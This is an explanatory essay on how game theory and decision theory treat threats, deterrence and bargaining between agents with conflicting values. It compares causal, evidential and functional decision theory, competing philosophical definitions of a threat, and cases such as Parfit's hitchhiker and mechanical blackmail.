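# Threats, deterrence and trade between agents with incompatible values

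## What do game theory and decision theory assume about these agents?

Agents that want different things can trade with, threaten, punish or obstruct one another. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each agent's result depends on what the others choose. Decision theory studies what makes a single agent's choice rational. Both fields deal with threats. A threat is roughly a policy, announced or implied, of harming a target unless it complies, where the harm would be pointless if the target's behaviour could not change. Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it known that a penalty will follow.

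Threats and deterrence are hard to tell apart, as readers of the web novel *planecrash* have found. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it with the pseudonymous lintamande and filled it with lectures on decision theory. Its ideal agents ignore threats, reasoning that giving in once invites more demands, but they also keep deterrent commitments of their own. One side's deterrent can look like a threat to the other. In the 1950s, the Eisenhower administration warned of massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin. An American could call this deterrence, while a Soviet leader with a strict rule of ignoring threats could call it a threat and ignore it.

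Some readers also doubt that the novel's advice applies outside its setting. Its hero argues that someone who must either give up his shoes or have his arm broken should fight back, even though the broken arm is worse. One reader, in the online discussion *Rational actors don't respond to threats*, thinks this is true only in the hero's home society, where serious people have worked hard to make it true. On that reading, whether refusal is worthwhile depends on what everybody else expects, and game theory is most useful for analysing such expectations.

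### Dividing ten dollars

Game theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Under uncertainty, the agent calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying the number for each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total. An even chance of an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent is indifferent between this gamble and a sure outcome worth 5. The agent need not be selfish, since it may assign high numbers to outcomes in which strangers do well, a coral reef survives or an enemy suffers.

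Utilities have no natural unit or zero. If we multiply all of Alice's utilities by 1,000 and add 7 to each, she will make exactly the same choices, so the new numbers describe her equally well. We therefore can't tell from two utility functions alone whether Alice gains more than Bob loses. That comparison needs an extra assumption about how their scales relate, such as that a dollar matters equally to both, and we can't infer that assumption from either agent's choices.

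Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob 10 dollars if they can agree on how to split it, and each cares only about their own share. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, and this no-deal outcome is called their disagreement point. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one agent better off and nobody worse off. Going from no deal to 5 dollars each is a Pareto improvement, and so is going from no deal to 9 dollars for Alice and 1 for Bob. Going from 9 and 1 to an even split is not, because Alice loses 4 dollars.

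The gains from trade are the total amount by which a deal improves on the disagreement point, here 10 dollars. They shrink if either side has an alternative. If a neighbour will pay Alice 2 dollars if the talks fail, only 8 dollars remain to be gained, and a split that gives her 1 dollar would leave her worse off than no deal. Alice and Bob have incompatible values in the sense that they cannot both have all the money, but they are far from the extreme case in which every gain for one is an equal loss for the other and no deal could help both.

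The ultimatum game adds a procedure in which Alice proposes a split, in whole dollars, and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, each gets what she proposed; if he rejects, both get nothing. There is no second round. A strategy for Bob specifies his answer to every offer Alice might make, including offers she never makes.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Suppose Bob plans to reject anything under 5 dollars, and Alice offers 5. This is a Nash equilibrium because Alice would get nothing if she offered less and would give money away if she offered more, while Bob cannot do better than taking the 5. The same reasoning works if Bob's minimum is 2 dollars, or 9, and Alice offers exactly that, so the concept rules out very little here.

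Subgame perfection is a stricter test. It requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the players never get to. Suppose Alice offers 1 dollar. Bob must choose between 1 dollar and nothing, so rejecting is a mistake by his own standards, and the plan to reject anything under 5 fails the test. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance* describes how to find the strategies that pass by backward induction, which means working out the last move first, then the move before it, and so on back to the beginning. Bob will take any positive amount, so Alice offers him 1 dollar. (She may offer nothing if he accepts when he is indifferent.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a fuller account, from utility through equilibria to subgame perfection.

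People do not play this way. *Subgame Perfect Application*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, reports results from ultimatum games over 1,000 units at three different stakes, the highest worth 25 times the lowest. At the highest stakes, proposers offered 423 units on average, and responders rejected 12 of the 32 offers below 250 units. At the middle stakes, they rejected 10 of 21 such offers. These responders may have been irrational or, as the slides also suggest, the payoffs may be wrong because people care about equity as well as money. The second explanation would preserve the theory, but money would then be a poor guide to anyone's utility.

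Subgame perfection, as Jackson and colleagues put it, imposes credibility in circumstances the players never reach. Bob's announcement that he will reject a low offer is a bluff by this test, because carrying it out would hurt him too, and most extortion is a bluff for the same reason. Unfortunately, deterrents that would harm the country using them also fail the test. For example, a threat to start a nuclear war over West Berlin is not credible, because a country that has already lost the city gains nothing by carrying it out.

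### Chicken

An agent can get around the test by commitment, which means fixing a policy in advance and following it even when doing so is against its interests at the time. The standard example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each must choose whether to swerve without knowing what the other will choose. Say that both get 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0.

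The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other keeps going, and nothing in the game determines which driver swerves. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Each then expects a payoff of 8/3 whether they swerve or not, and they crash one time in nine. Each would get slightly more, 3, if both swerved, but that is not an equilibrium because each driver would then rather keep going.

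If one driver rips out her steering wheel and throws it out the window, she can no longer swerve, so the other driver does best to get out of the way. This works only if he sees her do it in time to swerve, and has not just done the same.

### Three decision theories

Throwing away a steering wheel is a crude method of becoming predictable. Suppose the other driver is simply a good judge of character and can tell what she will do. Should she then choose differently? Decision theorists disagree, and their disagreement is narrower than it first looks. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the three main theories as versions of a single rule, which is to choose the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

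EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* → *o*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome, and P(*a* → *o*) is the probability that *o* would occur if the agent did *a*. The dispute between decision theories is entirely about how to interpret this "if".

A useful test case is a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Two agents who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1,000,000 dollars. If both defect, each gets 1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets 1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. (Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars as their unit of utility throughout.)

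Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best causal effects. When she considers a different act, she changes only what that act would cause and holds everything else fixed. Her twin is in another room, so her choice cannot affect his. Whatever he does, she gets 1,000 dollars more by defecting, so she defects. He reasons the same way, and both leave with 1,000 dollars. CDT still has a clear appeal, because it is hard to see why anyone should choose an act for the sake of something it does not cause.

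Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. She cooperates, because learning that she had cooperated would mean that her twin had almost certainly cooperated too. EDT's weakness is that it doesn't distinguish useful correlations from accidental ones. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can take either 1 dollar or 100 dollars. She believes that she nearly always takes the 1 dollar, except when a cosmic ray has scrambled her choice, in which case she needs a 1,000-dollar medical check-up. Taking the 100 dollars would therefore be bad news, so she takes the 1 dollar.

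Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement for both, treats an agent's choice as the output of a procedure that may also be running, or be accurately modelled, elsewhere. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, summarise it as "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave." An FDT agent in the twin dilemma reasons that her procedure and her twin's will give the same answer, and she prefers the world where that answer is "cooperate". She ignores the cosmic rays because they do not depend on her procedure.

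When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour subjunctively depends on it. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048 will both display 7336 if they work properly, even though no signal passes between them. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, because choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. On this view, an agent and an accurate predictor of that agent are like the two calculators doing the same sum, so an agent who imagines acting differently should imagine the prediction changing too.

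FDT has a serious gap. To compare her options, an FDT agent must imagine her procedure giving an output it does not give, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 equals something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and they say that working out what subjunctively depends on what is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They regard the difficulty as technical and note that people cope with it in practice, but MacDermott and colleagues write that nobody can yet say how an FDT agent could find out what she needs to know, even in principle. The twin dilemma stipulates the dependence, but when two strangers have only a rough idea of each other, it is much less clear what an FDT agent should believe.

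### Parfit's hitchhiker

The twin dilemma separates CDT from the other two theories, and a story that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit separates FDT from the others. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a lift to the city if she will withdraw 1,000 dollars on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce this but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing 1,000,000 dollars.

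Once the CDT agent is safe in the city, paying would only cause her to lose 1,000 dollars, so she would not pay. The EDT agent would not pay either, because she already knows that she is in the city, and learning that she had paid would only be bad news. In the desert, both agents can foresee that they would not pay, so neither can honestly promise to, and the driver almost always leaves them there.

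The FDT agent pays. The driver's judgement depends on what the agent's decision procedure would do in the city, so the agent compares paying with refusing across the whole scenario. If the driver is 99% accurate about both honest passengers and liars, an agent who would pay loses 1,000 dollars with probability 0.99 and 1,000,000 with probability 0.01, an expected loss of 10,990 dollars. An agent who would refuse loses 1,000,000 dollars with probability 0.99, an expected loss of 990,000. With these stakes, paying is the better policy whenever the driver's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

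Strangely, the FDT agent hands over the money after she has seen that she is safe. She does this because she is updateless. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a complete mapping from what she might observe to what she would then do. She picks the policy with the highest expected utility without first conditioning on what she has observed, and then carries out her part of it. She still knows that she is in the city, but she doesn't use that fact to narrow the set of situations over which she judges the policy.

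FDT thus combines two ideas, updatelessness and subjunctive dependence, which MacDermott and colleagues separate. They work out what six theories imply for the twin dilemma and for a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares show to be equivalent to the hitchhiker's. In that problem, a predictor puts 1,000,000 dollars in a transparent box only if it expects the agent to leave another 1,000 dollars behind after seeing that the box is full. Their results, with the box problem restated as the hitchhiker's, are as follows.

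| Theory | Pays the driver? | Cooperates with a twin? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | No |
| EDT | No | Yes |
| FDT without updatelessness | No | Yes |
| Updateless CDT | Yes | No |
| Updateless EDT | Yes | Yes |
| FDT | Yes | Yes |

An updateless version of CDT is enough to justify paying the driver, without subjunctive dependence, because the driver's judgement is caused by the kind of agent she is looking at. Subjunctive dependence matters in the twin's case, because nothing the agent does can affect the twin.

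Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it is rational to pay, because agents who pay end up better off. They add that CDT and EDT agents would gladly bind themselves to pay if they could, and that if binding oneself is rational, so is acting as though one had. Causal decision theorists can accept that binding oneself is rational but deny that this makes it rational to pay without being bound. On their view, being the sort of person who pays may be very lucky, but it does not follow that paying makes sense once the payment can no longer affect the outcome. Some of them accept that a rational agent would want to change how she makes decisions before getting into such a situation, and see no contradiction in that.

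They can add that someone could invent a case that rewards any rule, however silly. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a predictor that enriches only people who always choose the alphabetically first option. They answer that the driver does not care how her passenger decides, only whether the passenger will pay. That distinction seems reasonable, although they admit that they cannot yet define a "fair" problem precisely. It still leaves a dispute about whether a policy's success counts in favour of each act that belongs to it, and repeating that the policy earns more money will not settle that dispute.

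All these stories also assume that somebody can predict the agent. MacDermott and colleagues observe that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors, whereas other agents can copy or inspect a computer program. If prediction is good enough, an updateless driver in a game of Chicken doesn't need to throw away her steering wheel. She can adopt a policy of never swerving, which the other driver will foresee, but he can adopt the same policy for the same reason.

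## What distinguishes a threat from deterrence, a warning or a refusal to trade?

Two drivers who both refuse to swerve can each call the other's policy a threat and their own a deterrent. Judging between them requires a definition of a threat, and at least five are in use. Under all of them, an ordinary armed robber is making a threat, but they differ on whether a person who turns down a bad offer is making one. That difference matters a lot to anyone who has resolved to ignore threats.

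### Acts the speaker would rather avoid

The classic definition of a threat comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In his account, you make a threat when you declare that you will respond to something the other party does in a way you would plainly prefer not to when the time came. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning, because he would be glad to call them. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat, assuming he does not want to shoot anybody.

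A warning tells the other side something true about the speaker's incentives, and both sides may be better off for it. Schelling's example in *An Essay on Bargaining* is a firm that will cut its prices if a competitor does. A credible threat also requires commitment. In the ultimatum game, for example, Bob is bluffing when he says he will reject a low offer, unless he has somehow bound himself to do so.

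It makes no difference how badly the threatener would hurt himself by carrying out the threat. The game theorists Luce and Raiffa had described threats with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me," which requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Schelling replied that the target only needs to know what the threatener will do and what she herself prefers. In his example, a man threatens to blow his brains out all over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. If you know he has arranged things so that he will have no choice but to do it, you will hand over the toast, just as you would if he had threatened to throw his scrambled eggs at you.

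The definition gives odd results when the commitment comes before the announcement. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, takes the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove* as an extreme case of commitment. An atomic explosion on Soviet territory sets it off, and it then contaminates the entire atmosphere. Once the Soviets have built it, telling the Americans about it only passes on true information. Schelling accepts this consequence. When a commitment precedes its announcement, he writes, the first step changes the incentives and the second is in effect a warning. (In the film, the Soviets build the device and do not tell the Americans.)

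Schelling also mentions giving sadists the power to punish as a way to make a threat believable. A sadist wants to carry out the punishment, so by this definition his announcement of it is a warning rather than a threat, though the difference would matter little to his victims. The same is true of an agent that has changed its own preferences so that it enjoys punishing.

Readers of *planecrash* have compared the novel's use of the word with a textbook definition, which one of them credits to Philip Straffin's *Game Theory and Strategy*. Alice threatens Bob when she says that if he does X, she will do Y, and Y would leave both of them worse off than if she held back. Writing U with a subscript for each player's utility, this means:

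U_Alice(X, Y) < U_Alice(X, not Y) and U_Bob(X, Y) < U_Bob(X, not Y)

The threat should deter Bob if he believes it, would lose more from Y than he would gain from X, and does not expect Alice to do Y anyway.

This is close to Schelling's definition but improves on it by explicitly requiring harm to the target. Taken literally, Schelling's wording also covers promises, because someone who promises to pay for a mown lawn would rather keep the money once the lawn is mown. Under the textbook definition, a promise is instead an act that leaves Alice worse off and Bob better off. If an act would benefit Alice and harm Bob, she can promise not to do it but cannot threaten him with it, because he will expect her to do it regardless.

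An armed robber's demand can be a threat or a warning, depending on whether he would prefer to shoot a victim who resists. If a gunshot would bring the police, he would rather not fire, and his demand is a threat. If he would be safer with the victim dead, it is a warning. Most people would call both demands threats, but they have different consequences for a victim who plainly cannot understand them. The first robber may give up on that victim, who then benefits from not understanding, while the second robber will shoot.

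The ultimatum game is a harder case. A responder who says he will reject an offer of 4 out of 10 dollars is making a threat under both definitions, because rejecting it would cost him 4 dollars and the proposer 6. The same is true of any refusal of a deal that would leave the refuser slightly better off, which includes a large part of ordinary haggling.

### Deterring and compelling

The responder's policy could be both a deterrent and a threat, because deterrence is a purpose and a threat is one means of achieving it. Slantchev illustrates this with North Korea's nuclear programme. A government could threaten to cut off aid or strike North Korea's power plants, or it could promise investment, either to stop the programme from starting or to get the country to give it up. Whoever makes a threat bears the burden of carrying it out if it fails, whereas whoever makes a promise bears the burden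 of keeping it if it succeeds.

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling coined the word "compellence" for pressing someone to do something, rather than deterring them from doing it. Suppose my car is blocking your road. I can deter you from driving on just by staying there, because the decision to collide is yours. To make me move by threatening to hit me, you must be going too fast to stop, but still leave me enough time to start my engine. You also need to set a deadline. Slantchev faults Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis, for telling the Soviets that he would wait for an answer until hell froze over, when they needed only to stall until their missiles worked.

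When the aim is to compel someone, it can also be unclear how much they must do. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. Both kinds of threat need an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that standing still will keep them safe. Someone who deters can demonstrate this every day by not shooting, but it is harder to demand a mile of territory and prove that you will not come back for another.

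Deterrence does not always involve a threat. The homeowner's warning about the police deters trespassers. Paying an enemy for each year it doesn't attack might also deter an invasion, although Slantchev points out that the money could strengthen the enemy. Some threats, such as a robber's, are meant to compel rather than deter. The Eisenhower administration's policy on West Berlin was a threat used to deter, since nobody would have gained by carrying it out, so the American who called it deterrence and the Soviet leader who called it a threat were both right.

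Whether someone is deterring or compelling depends on what counts as the status quo, which the parties may dispute. Getting an opponent to end an occupation or a blockade is much like compellence, even if we call it deterring the opponent from continuing. Schelling adds that once fighting over a territory has started, the strategies for holding it and for taking it may hardly differ.

### Worse than what?

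Schelling and the textbook focus on the threatener's incentives, while most philosophers have focused on the target. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls the philosophers' accounts "coercee-focused" and traces their recent dominance to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Nozick's conditions. P coerces Q into not doing A when:

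1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to A with a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

The conditions do not yet separate threats from offers, which have the same form. Both a robber and a company selling a life-saving drug can say "your money or your life". The encyclopedia classes a proposal as a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than a baseline. The robber is making a threat because he will hurt her if she keeps her wallet, whereas people who keep their wallets normally come to no harm. If she does not pay a travel agent, she gets no holiday, but people do not normally get free holidays, so the agent is making an offer.

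Payoffs alone cannot distinguish a threat from a trade, as an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios* shows. Alice and Bob have 10,000 dollars each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her 500 dollars to press, and she demands 1,000 dollars for not pressing it. If Bob pays, Alice is 1,500 dollars better off and Bob 9,000 dollars better off than if she presses it, so the deal resembles a profitable trade. It looks like extortion only when we compare it with what Alice would have done if she had just been looking after her own money, which is to leave the button alone.

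Nozick's baseline was the normal, natural or expected course of events, which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He saw that the two can differ. In his best-known case, a slave owner who beats his slave every day offers to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what morality requires, and "threat" seems the better description.

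In another of Nozick's cases, a drug supplier who normally charges an addict 20 dollars for a dose demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. Morality presumably requires that the addict get no drug, so a moral baseline would make the new terms an offer, but Nozick calls them a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* objects that he has switched from one baseline to the other. His rule, however, was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the world where nobody beats him, and the addict prefers the old terms.

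This rule would also count a baker's price rise as a threat, because it gives her customers worse terms than they expected. *Coercion (2026)*, a handout for an ethics course, uses this kind of case to argue that the drug supplier may be making a bad or unfair offer, but not a threat. A second handout, also titled *Coercion (2026)*, attributes a similar objection to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who proposed a "subtraction baseline" that leaves the speaker's contribution out of the comparison. Without the baker, her customers would have no bread from her at any price, so she is not threatening them. The robber is threatening his victim, who would be walking home if the robber weren't there.

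Alan Wertheimer's solution was to use as the baseline what the recipient ought to have, which in practice usually means what she has a right to. A landlord who says he will evict tenants unless they pay is then not threatening them, provided that they have no right to stay for free. This seems more plausible, but it turns disagreements about threats into disagreements about rights. In June 1945, when French troops were occupying part of northern Italy, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army, which depended completely on American supplies, would get no more until the troops withdrew. Whether this was a threat or a refusal to keep giving depends on whether France was entitled to the supplies or they were a gift, which can't be determined from the message alone.

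Nozick also cared about why the speaker makes the announcement. The first handout goes through four versions of a case in which an employer says that he will close the business if his workers vote for a union:

- He would rather stay open and commits himself to closing to influence the vote. This is a threat.
- He does not care either way and makes the announcement to influence the vote. This is also a threat.
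- He would really prefer to close, but makes a truthful announcement in order to influence the vote. This is disputed.
- He would really prefer to close and only wants the workers to know. This is a warning.

Schelling's account easily covers the third employer, who is describing what he wants to do anyway. The handout compares him to a teacher who tells a lazy student that she is going to fail. The teacher hopes to change her behaviour, but she would fail whatever he hoped, so it seems natural to call this a warning. The second employer is harder to classify on Schelling's account, because someone who does not care whether he closes does not prefer staying open. Nozick's account fits ordinary usage better in this case.

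### Acts that are pointless if nobody responds

The characters in *planecrash* use "threat" in another sense. They reason that nobody would make a threat unless they expected the target to respond. This suggests testing for a threat by asking whether the act would still make sense if the target's behaviour could not change.

Dath ilan, the hero's home world, builds its criminal law around this idea. Its government imposes only penalties that it would have reason to impose once somebody has broken the law. It exiles murderers, for example, because exile protects everyone else even if the prospect of it deters nobody. In Golarion, the world where the hero ends up, tax evaders face crucifixion, and the state gains nothing from crucifying them unless it frightens people into paying. Crucifixion is therefore a threat and exile is not, although exile may deter people too.

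The dath ilani avoid threats partly because they find them distasteful, but also because they believe that ideal agents would not give in to them, and they do not want a civilisation that would stop working if its citizens became more rational. The usual view of law is very different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Aquinas thought that the law needs "force and fear" to restrain people who will not listen to words. Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody could safely go first in keeping a contract unless some power could punish the other side for breaking it. Aquinas and Hobbes may both be right about humans even if the dath ilani are right about ideal agents.

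The response test needs to specify whose behaviour is held fixed. Suppose a landlord spends 3,000 dollars evicting a tenant who owes 1,000, so that her other tenants will keep paying. If we hold only this tenant's behaviour fixed, the eviction makes sense because of its effect on the others. If we hold everybody's behaviour fixed, it wastes at least 2,000 dollars. The second version seems to be the intended one, since under the first a state could crucify one evader to frighten the rest and still pass the test. But under the second version, much ordinary law enforcement counts as a threat.

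Sadists pass the test, as they passed Schelling's, because they would enjoy crucifying even people who could not be influenced. Rejecting 4 dollars fails the test because the responder gives up the money for nothing unless proposers make better offers as a result.

The policy of ignoring all threats fails in the same way, because under the response test it is itself a threat. If a threatener is committed to carrying out the threat, refusing is usually worse than giving in. Refusing makes sense because it might stop people from making threats, so it is an attempt to influence them by being willing to accept a result that is bad for both sides.

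### Asking for more than a fair share

Some readers infer that the novel must also be relying on an idea of fairness. On this reading, a policy is a threat if it seeks more than a fair share, but not if it only defends one. A responder who rejects anything under 5 dollars leaves the proposer free to take 5, and an agent who refuses threats leaves everybody free to make a deal that is good for both sides. A robber leaves his victim with less than she could get under any reasonable arrangement. (The novel's own rule is less blunt, and has the responder accept unfair offers some of the time.)

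Immanuel Kant defended legal coercion in a somewhat similar way. He thought that coercion hinders freedom but can be justified when used against someone who is hindering the freedom of others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a more practical explanation of why people condemn extortion and accept retaliation. Most agents are worse off in a world where extortion works, whereas the possibility of proportionate retaliation can keep everybody cooperating. The same reasoning also explains laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. If a pure egoist would otherwise leave a stranger to drown, threatening him with punishment is technically extortion, but the average person is better off with the law.

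A weakness of the fairness test is that people disagree about what is fair. If Alice thinks she did more of the work and deserves 6 dollars, while Bob thinks they deserve 5 each, each can sincerely believe that the other is making a threat. The test also draws a sharp line between nearly identical demands. If the fair share is 5 dollars, insisting on 5 is a defence but insisting on 5.01 is a threat, even though the harm is almost the same. And if "fair" means in proportion to bargaining power, an agent with nothing to offer or withhold is due nothing, so taking all its possessions would not count as seeking more than a fair share.

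Mitchell Berman has argued that threatening is wrong because the threatened act is wrong. This account works well for the ultimatum game, since people are usually entitled to turn down offers. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, thinks that it misses something. He compares a credible bluff, in which the speaker says he will harm someone but does not mean it, with a deliberately false warning about harm from another source. Both speakers lie and neither goes on to hurt anybody, yet the bluff is likely to be more wrong, and wrong in a different way. If he is right, part of the wrong lies in how a threatener treats the target rather than in the threatened act.

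### Seven cases

The definitions are easiest to compare by applying them to the same cases, with the following facts assumed. The robber would rather not fire, because a shot would bring the police. The landlord charges a fair rent and can easily find another tenant. The buyer really has found a cheaper seller. Murderers are dangerous to keep around, and crucifying a tax evader recovers no tax. The doomsday device kills everybody, including its builders, if anyone attacks them.

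| Case | Schelling | Textbook | Nozick | Response test | Fairness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robber with a gun | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| A landlord who evicts non-payers | Warning | No threat | No threat | No threat | No threat |
| A buyer who will leave for a cheaper seller | Warning | No threat | No threat, if buyers normally do this | No threat | No threat |
| A responder who rejects 4 of 10 dollars | Threat | Threat | Threat, if the proposer could expect him to accept | Threat | No threat |
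| Exile of murderers | Warning | No threat | No threat | No threat | No threat |
| Crucifixion of tax evaders | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat | No threat, if the tax is fair |
| A doomsday device | Threat to build, warning to announce | Threat | Threat | Threat | No threat, if it only guards against attack |

Changing the facts changes many of the answers. If the buyer has no cheaper seller and hopes that nobody calls his bluff, he is making a threat by the first, second and fourth definitions. By the same definitions, the landlord is making a threat if her flat would stand empty for a year. Schelling's definition and the textbook's agree on every case except the device. The response test agrees with them, differing mainly where the threatener cares about what third parties will learn.

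Nozick's account has trouble with exile as a punishment for murder. A murderer can expect exile and has no right to avoid it, so the state is not threatening him, whether the baseline is what he can expect or what he has a right to. But most people think the criminal law does coerce potential murderers, and that it should. According to the encyclopedia, moralised accounts such as Wertheimer's generally have difficulty with justified coercion because they tie coercion so closely to wrongdoing.

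The fairness test gives the wrong result when a state threatens to crucify people who don't pay a tax. If the tax is fair, the state is only defending its fair share, and the test allows any penalty. It needs an added requirement that the penalty be proportionate. The doomsday device raises the same problem on a larger scale. The same device could just as easily back up a demand for tribute, in which case it would count as a threat under the test.

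The response test is probably good enough for describing what people do. It picks out harms meant only to change behaviour, without settling anybody's rights. But it doesn't work as a guide to what to ignore. Suppose a proposer and a responder both use this test to identify threats and strictly ignore them. The proposer offers 4 dollars. The responder says he will reject anything under 5, which the proposer classes as a threat and ignores. She offers 4 again next time, he rejects it again, and neither ever gets any money.

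## Why refuse a threat when paying would cost less?

Refusing to give in to threats is meant to deter people from making them, but a target only has to choose after someone has made one. Suppose he can pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, and nobody else will ever find out what he does. A causal decision theorist will tell him to pay, because paying leaves him $999,000 better off than refusing, and refusing can't undo the threat. If other people were watching, he might refuse to protect his reputation, and a causal decision theorist could agree, so the dispute is about one-off threats made in private.

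Even when paying is a victim's best response to a threat, he would have been better off if the threatener had expected him to refuse. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates this with Donald, who has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy, who has found out. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out and both of them suffer. He would do better to pay, and since Stormy knows this, she blackmails him. If she thought he was irrational enough to expose her, she would leave him alone. Most decision theorists accept that irrational people sometimes do better in this way, while defenders of functional decision theory conclude that refusing was not irrational.

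### The bomb and the coconut

Derek Parfit rejected that kind of inference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), long before anyone proposed FDT. He defines a threat much as the textbook does, and imagines people who cannot deceive each other and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. There, a person would benefit from becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, however bad the result. Everyone would believe a threat-fulfiller's threats, so such a person could use them to deter attacks, demand the largest share of any joint project, or enslave people by threatening mutual destruction.

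Two such people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could blow the island up. He forces the other to work for him by repeatedly threatening to set it off. Killing him would not free her, because the bomb will explode unless he regularly dials a secret number. The only limit on his power is that he must leave her life worth living, since otherwise she would have no reason to give in.

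She can escape by becoming a "threat-ignorer", someone who ignores threats even when she knows that this will be worse for her. The bomber can see that she has changed. Another threat would end in an explosion that killed him too, so he stops making them. Parfit thinks it is rational for her to change herself like this, because she takes a small risk to escape a wretched life. He adds that the bomber was foolish not to have threatened in advance to ignore any such change.

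By bad luck, the bomber then briefly forgets that she has changed and demands a coconut she has just picked. She refuses, knowing what will follow, and he blows them both up. Parfit says that her refusal is irrational, because it is disastrous for her and better for no one. But Parfit does not think that she herself is irrational. He calls her "rationally irrational", since she is acting on a belief she had good reason to acquire.

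Parfit assumes that she could not have changed without coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. The belief was useful, but that does not make it true. He compares this to a man with a fatal illness who pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget the arrangement, because he could not keep the belief if he remembered where it came from.

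David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it follows from the disposition that the agent can expect to be best for them. Parfit (2001) replied in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with the same island example and with cases of temporary insanity. He agreed with Schelling that it might be worth going mad for a while to defeat an armed robber, but denied that this would make the things one did while mad rational.

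The coconut case is a slightly awkward objection to FDT. The bomber makes his last threat because he has forgotten something, so a policy of giving in only to forgetful threateners would not encourage deliberate threats. If the victim could reliably recognise forgetfulness, and nobody could fake it, an FDT agent in her place might hand over the coconut. A better test would use a victim who can't tell a threat made by mistake from a calculated one.

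### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case of this kind, which they take from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein. It works as follows:

1. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. If it comes out, each of them will lose 1,000,000 dollars.
2. She writes a computer program that will publish it. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. The target can, but only by wiring her 1,000 dollars within 24 hours.
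3. She predicts what the target would do if she ran the program, and runs it only if she predicts that he would pay. Her predictions are perfect.
4. When the program starts, it automatically sends the target a letter. He receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

Carrying out the threat would hurt the blackmailer too, so her target might doubt that she would do it. The program removes that doubt by binding her to carry it out, but she commits to this only after checking that the target will give in.

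A CDT agent who gets the letter pays, because the program is already running and he would rather lose 1,000 dollars than 1,000,000. An EDT agent pays too, because once he knows the letter has come, refusing would only be evidence that he is about to lose 1,000,000 dollars. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she sends letters to both. Before she made her prediction, both would have paid to bind themselves to refuse.

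An FDT agent compares what would happen if his decision procedure responded to the letter by paying or by refusing. If it paid, the blackmailer would foresee this and run the program, and he would lose 1,000 dollars. If it refused, she would foresee that and not send him a letter, so he chooses to refuse.

EDT agents will also pay when there is no threat. In Yudkowsky and Soares's "XOR blackmail", a homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to her only if she has no termites and will pay 1,000 dollars on getting the letter, or if she has termites and will not pay. An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying would mean that her house is sound. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, an agent who would pay gets the letter 90%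 of the time and wastes 900 dollars on average. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

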